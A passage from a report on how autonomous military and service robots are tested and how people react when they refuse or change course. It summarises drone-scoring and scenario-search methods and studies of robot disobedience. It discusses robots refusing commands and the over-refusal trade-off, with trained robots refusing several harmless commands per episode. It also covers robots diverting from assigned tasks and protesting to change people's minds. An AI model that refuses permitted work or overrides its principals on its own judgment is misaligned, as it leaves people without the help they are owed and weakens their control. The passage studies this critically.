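Kitware leads that team and received $3.9 million for the work, according to Kitware (2024). In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) break the Pentagon's five principles for AI down into 135 things that a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle. Their test drone had to search an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and report what it found. They ran it in 215 configurations that differed in the number of civilians, their distance and how well the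 targets were hidden.

The drone classified military and civilian objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often failed to avoid marking targets close to civilian bystanders, as it was supposed to, even in the easy configurations. A single score for mission success would have hidden this failure. Better cameras would not have helped, because the drone could already identify civilians. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the drone where civilians are likely to be present.

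Under this scoring method, a drone's score can rise when it fails a behaviour. The drone earns points for each measured behaviour it passes, based on the difficulty of the run, and a group of behaviours gets the lowest score among those passed. In the paper's example, a system that passes all three behaviours scores 30. If it fails the easiest one, its score rises to 50, so a commander who saw only this score would prefer the worse run. The failure shows up in a second number, the share of behaviours passed, which falls from 100 to 67 per cent.

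"Ethical difficulty" is also narrower than the term suggests. In the worked examples it depends on rain, fog, time of day and altitude, and the easiest of these factors sets the level for the whole run, so that a success in mixed conditions isn't overrated. But on this scale, choosing between a dying Marine and dying patients would count as easy on a clear day at noon. Users can add other factors, as the researchers did with civilians, and someone would have to add one for competing duties.

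### Finding the hard cases

With so few real emergencies to learn from, testers need to choose their simulated ones well. Saab and MIT are working on this for ASIMOV. Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED-SET*, describe a method that learns which scenarios are worth running. In one of their cases, a drone searches for fires and decides whether to spray a chemical retardant. The method works in a loop:

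1. Simulate a pair of scenarios and record measurable results, such as chemical damage and the risk that fire spreads.
2. Ask a language model which result better fits a written criterion. In this case, the criterion favours high chemical damage and a high risk of spread, so that the search heads for trouble.
3. Update a statistical model of both the results and the preferences.
4. Pick the next pair, partly where the model is uncertain and partly where it expects a strong match.

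This method found up to twice as many of the wanted scenarios as competing methods. For the medic, it could find the combinations of wound, cargo and distance where a small change reverses the decision, instead of using thousands of runs on clear-cut cases such as sprained ankles. Because the method deliberately searches for bad cases, testers would still need a random sample to estimate the failure rate.

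The method uses a language model because asking people to compare hundreds of pairs takes too long. Parashar and colleagues warn that the model's judgments may depend on the wording of the prompt, and that people should keep checking them. The method also needs a complete list of what to measure. If nobody lists the patients waiting at the hospital, the search will never look for scenarios in which they die. The method helps people apply an ethical standard they have already chosen, and Parashar and colleagues take no position on whether any such standard is correct.

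Arkin, Wagner and colleagues make that choice more explicit in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Arkin designed the ethical governor, and his co-authors include engineers from Lockheed Martin. Their scale combines a number with optional letters. Zero means the proposed use of the weapon is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean improvements on that minimum. The letters record ethical abilities beyond what the law requires. An "A", for example, means the system deliberately tries to reduce harm to civilians, rather than merely not intending to harm them. They have published the method but no scores.

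Scoring law and ethics separately would suit the robot medic, since the Geneva Convention settles some of its choices and leaves others open. The robot would get a zero if it treated its own side's wounded before enemy wounded who needed care more urgently. The law might allow it either to stop for the Marine or to drive on and report. The letter would then show which option its commanders had wanted and whether the robot took it.

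REBAR's testers can replace the drone's vision with perfect information from the simulator, or with information degraded by a known amount. This may be the most useful idea for testing the medic. An army could run the medic past the same simulated Marine twice, once using its camera and once using perfect information. If it stops only with perfect information, the engineers should work on its perception. If it drives past both times, they should check whether its program followed the rules. If it did, the commanders should reconsider the rules.

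## How do people react when a robot refuses or changes course?

Even if the robot medic's rules are right, the people it works with may not accept its decisions. A hospital that stops trusting the medic may go back to human drivers, and an operator who resents its refusals may override good refusals as well as bad ones. Researchers have tested how people react to disobedient robots, mostly by showing participants short stories or videos.

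### A robot that would not block an emergency exit

*Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction* (Briggs and Wasylyshyn, 2025), a US Naval Research Laboratory study, compared an obedient robot with one that disobeyed for a good reason. The researchers recruited 60 volunteers from two Navy centres and analyzed answers from the 55 who passed enough attention checks. Each volunteer read about two warehouse robots that had carried out a first command identically. A remote worker then told each robot to put a pallet in a spot that happened to be in front of an emergency exit. One robot said "Okay" and blocked the exit. The other refused and explained that obeying would violate safety regulations.

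The volunteers rated both robots on three established trust questionnaires and on a single question about trustworthiness.

| Average rating | Scale | Obedient robot | Disobedient robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in its performance | 0 to 5 | 3.62 | 4.27 |
| Trust in its morals | 0 to 5 | 3.46 | 4.26 |
| Willingness to rely on it | 1 to 7 | 2.86 | 4.38 |
| How often trust-related descriptions fit it | 11 steps | 8.63 | 9.63 |
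| "Trustworthy" | 0 to 5 | 2.84 | 3.75 |

The disobedient robot did better than the obedient one on every overall measure. But its score for reliance was only just above the midpoint of 4, so the volunteers were lukewarm about depending on it. They were clearly unwilling to depend on the obedient robot. They were equally keen to have a way to monitor each robot.

The volunteers rated the disobedient robot worse at following directions and 0.76 steps less predictable. Individual answers varied so much that the difference in predictability could be chance, but Briggs and Wasylyshyn had found a similar drop in an earlier study. An officer planning a delivery needs predictability most, so a robot can gain trust in general and still be harder to plan around.

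Only the disobedient robot mentioned the exit, so the two robots differed in more than obedience. On the questionnaire's 11-point scale, the disobedient robot's biggest leads were for providing appropriate information (4.16 points) and feedback (2.69). Some of its advantage may therefore come from speaking up rather than from disobeying. A third robot that warned the worker and then placed the pallet anyway would have helped separate the two effects.

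The volunteers also knew that the refusal was correct. Briggs and Wasylyshyn didn't test a robot that refuses without good reason or overlooks a hazard, and they warn that people might trust a robot that makes such errors less than one that always obeys. With the invented error rates used earlier, about 100 of the medic's 109 stops would be false, and the study covers only the other nine.

### Sympathy or an alternative

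Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, compared two styles of refusal. Their benchmark, the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, is a simulation, but they first surveyed 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine. The participants read ten stories in which someone asks a robot to do something clearly risky, such as carrying a crate stacked above its rated capacity. After each story, they rated one of three randomly chosen responses from 1 to 7.

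| Response | Example | Average trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance | The robot lifts the crate | 2.84 |
| Empathic refusal | It worries that the lift could harm itself or others | 6.11 |
| Constructive refusal | It offers to bring a dolly for the crate | 6.20 |

Participants in the Ukrainian survey judged constructive refusals safest and empathic refusals most empathic. Constructive refusals also scored highest for trust, but their lead of 0.09 points is too small to guide a designer. The later paper *Beyond Justification* (Briggs and Wasylyshyn, 2026) also suggests that adding something constructive to a refusal may make a robot seem more trustworthy. The survey can't show how people would rate a blunt refusal or a needless one, because nobody saw a bare "no" and every request was risky.

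### Results from simulated people

The rest of Kuzmenko and Shvai's results come from simulated people. A simulated person's trust is a number between 0 and 1 that changes according to a formula partly fitted to the survey. The robot receives a series of commands, each with a noisy estimate of its risk. The robot can comply, refuse in one of four styles, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. It learns by trial and error from a reward that puts safety first, then progress on the task, then the person's reactions.

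| Simulated robot | Risky commands that it obeyed with harmful results | Refusals per episode | Justified refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obeys everything | 70.2% | 0 | None |
| Refuses above a fixed level of risk | 25.8% | 10.6 | 91% |
| Learns when to refuse | 0.5% | 19.2 | 78% |

Training nearly eliminated harmful obedience, but needless refusals rose from about one per episode to about four. Kuzmenko and Shvai found the same trade-off when they compared four training methods on unfamiliar types of user, with disturbances such as noisier risk estimates. The safest method let through 8.3 per cent of risky commands with harmful results and refused 31.2 times per episode. The least safe let through 11.4 per cent and refused 25.5 times. The other two fell in between on both measures, and the safer of them refused more often. Kuzmenko and Shvai write in their abstract that the safest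 method, which blocks certain actions outright, "eliminates unsafe compliance", but its rate of harmful obedience was 1.3 per cent even in familiar conditions.

The robot did much worse when the researchers removed its options to ask for clarification or propose an alternative. In familiar conditions, it refused about as often as before but was worse at choosing which commands to refuse, and harmful obedience rose from 1.7 to 5 per cent. Like the off-switch game, this result favors robots that can do more than obey or refuse, but real people were not asked about either option in the survey.

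The simulation can't show how much trust a robot loses by refusing too often. In its formula, trust falls after a safety violation and fades over time, but needless refusals don't lower it. The trained robot in the table kept an average trust of 0.98 while refusing about four harmless commands per episode, though staff in a real hospital would probably be less patient with it.

### How sharply should a robot refuse?

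A robot can also be right to refuse but word the refusal badly. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams showed 58 Americans videos of a humanoid robot teaching two students the game Battleship. When one student leaves to take a phone call, the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot answers with a mild question, such as whether the student is sure about asking this, or with a rebuke that ends "It's wrong!" Every participant saw all four combinations of request and response.

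They found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint, and liked the robot less for it. The study found weaker evidence that they thought the mild question was too soft for the wallet, and the question did not clearly make them like the robot less. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a robot should refuse more sharply when the request is more serious, and use the milder wording when it is unclear which fits.

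The robot medic would rarely have reason to rebuke its commander. A commander who orders a delivery without knowing about the Marine hasn't asked for anything wrong, so the robot only needs to report what it has seen.

Mild responses also carry a risk when the request really is wrong. Briggs and colleagues cite experiments in which a robot could make an improper request seem more acceptable by asking for clarification instead of rejecting it. The mild question in the Battleship study had no such effect, perhaps because it never implied that the robot might agree. A robot can therefore safely ask "Is anyone using that exit?", but it probably shouldn't ask which wallet the student means.

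Sometimes a robot has two reasons to refuse. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues showed 97 people videos in which someone tells a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Each participant saw three requests and, for each one, watched four possible refusals and chose the one they preferred.

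| Reason the robot gives | Choices, out of 291 |
| --- | --- |
| The act would be wrong | 132 |
| It would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 |
| None | 20 |

Nearly 90 per cent of the choices included the moral reason, regardless of how hard the task was or how serious the harm. Participants split evenly on whether to add the practical reason. Some thought it was irrelevant, while others wanted to know what the robot could do. The experimenters had already explained the robot's abilities, so that information was less useful to participants than it would be to a stranger. A robot that ran Briggs and Scheutz's five checks in order and reported only the first failure would often give just the practical reason, the answer people liked least, because it checks ability before norms.

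### Does protest change what people do?

Briggs and Scheutz tested whether a robot's refusal would stop anyone, which ratings don't show. They used a small humanoid robot that had just built a red tower out of soda cans. Participants had to tell it to knock over several coloured towers. It knocked down the others on command but protested when told to destroy the red one, and began to show distress if the person insisted. After three repeated requests, it obeyed.

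According to Briggs and colleagues, nearly everyone who faced the protest before finishing the other towers redirected the robot to one of those. Many later returned to the red tower and tried again, but between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the protests ran out. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) compared a humanoid with a non-humanoid robot and found no significant difference in what people did. Protests also worked when they were written rather than spoken, according to *When Robots Object* (Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz).

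These experiments measured behaviour, which makes them stronger evidence than ratings of a story. But a hidden person controlled the robots, so the experiments show how a protest affects people, not whether a machine can detect when a protest is warranted. The robot also had no good reason to protest, since only a stack of cans was at stake. If a robot can change people's minds by acting distressed over a stack of cans, a robot medic that pleaded for the Marine might sway a commander who rightly wanted the medicine delivered. It would be safer for the medic to report the wound without pleading.

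### The excuse of obeying orders

People may also react differently to a machine's obedience than to a soldier's. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019) reports three surveys in which a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone must decide whether to carry out a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Superiors have approved the strike, but launching it would risk a child's life and cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack.

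Among respondents, 72 per cent were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI and 51 per cent about the drone. Those who were comfortable applied the same standard to the machines as to the pilot, and more than 80 per cent said the agent should launch. Malle and Scheutz (2021) reach the same conclusion about standards in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, a review of research on life-and-death decisions.

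But the respondents blamed the pilot more for cancelling than for launching, while they blamed the machines about equally for either. Malle and colleagues' explanation is that people see the pilot as part of a chain of command, which helps to justify a launch and makes cancelling look like defiance. People are less ready to see a machine as part of that chain, so going along with its superiors does less to excuse it, and going against them adds less blame.

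If this carries over to the medic, the public might partly excuse a human driver who passed the Marine under orders, but judge the robot as if it had made the choice alone. An army then could not count on the public to accept "it was following orders" as an excuse. Even soldiers have this excuse only up to a point, since the law requires them to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. The comparison is uncertain, though, because launching a missile is a deliberate attack, while driving past a casualty is a failure to help. The surveys also leave out people who weren't comfortable judging a machine, about half of those asked about the drone.

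Some of those people may object to the machine deciding at all. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* reports nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and the military. People disliked machines making these decisions even when the result was good, partly because they thought machines can't fully think or feel. This is compatible with the warehouse study, because the warehouse robot applied a safety regulation that nobody disputes, whereas the medic would be weighing one life against others. The same paper also tested whether limiting the machine to an advisory role would make it more acceptable. In the medic's case, that would mean reporting the Marine and letting the hospital decide.

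### The robot that was helping someone else

Nearly all these experiments concern refusals. A study by Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), also called *When Robots Say No*, came closer to the medic's situation. In it, 38 people played a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot partner. Some fires needed both of them. Halfway through, the player called the robot to a fire and it didn't come, because it was helping someone out of the building, which the player couldn't see. Half the players got the message "I'm busy." The other half were told that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. The robot returned after 30 seconds in both versions.

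| Trust in the robot, from 1 to 10 | "I'm busy" | With the reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just before | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation hardly reduced the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely, while players who were given no reason stayed wary. So even if the robot medic tells the hospital that it has stopped for a dying Marine, staff may trust it least in the first minute, when they will decide whether to override it.

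A longer questionnaire gives weaker evidence that the explanation helped. Overall trust fell by similar amounts, 6.35 points without the reason and 5.79 with it, although only the first drop was statistically significant. "I'm busy" is also curt, so some of the benefit may have come from politeness. The players also had to keep using the robot because they couldn't put out the larger fires without it, whereas hospital staff could stop calling the medic.

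The experiment still did not test the hardest part of a diversion, because the robot came back quickly, it had a good reason, and the delay hurt nobody. A better test for the medic would have people wait, over many days, for deliveries that matter to them from a robot that sometimes stops for a sandbag. It should record whether they override the robot or stop using it, as well as how much they say they trust it.

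### What approval can settle

Even if such a test found that most people approved of the medic stopping, the decision could still be wrong. Survey respondents judge the case as the researcher describes it, and a description that mentions the Marine's pain but not the patients' names will probably lead more people to side with the Marine. Trust ratings also partly measure agreement. Briggs and Wasylyshyn cite work by Malle and Elizabeth Phillips in which people's trust in a robot depended on whether its decision matched their own moral view.

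A majority may also approve of something the law forbids. Many people might prefer a medic that stops for their own side's wounded and drives past the enemy's, but the Geneva Convention would still require it to treat the wounded in order of urgency. More than 80 per cent support for the missile strike doesn't make it lawful, because that depends on the expected harm to civilians and the military advantage, which respondents could not check. Surveys are also unlikely to include the people affected by the robot's decision, such as the enemy soldier by the road or the patients waiting for the medicine.

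Commanders can still use these studies to predict whether staff will keep working with the robot medic, and to choose how it reports a stop. A short message that gives the reason, the expected delay and a way to object would fit most of the evidence. Commanders can't use the studies to decide how sure the medic should be before it stops.
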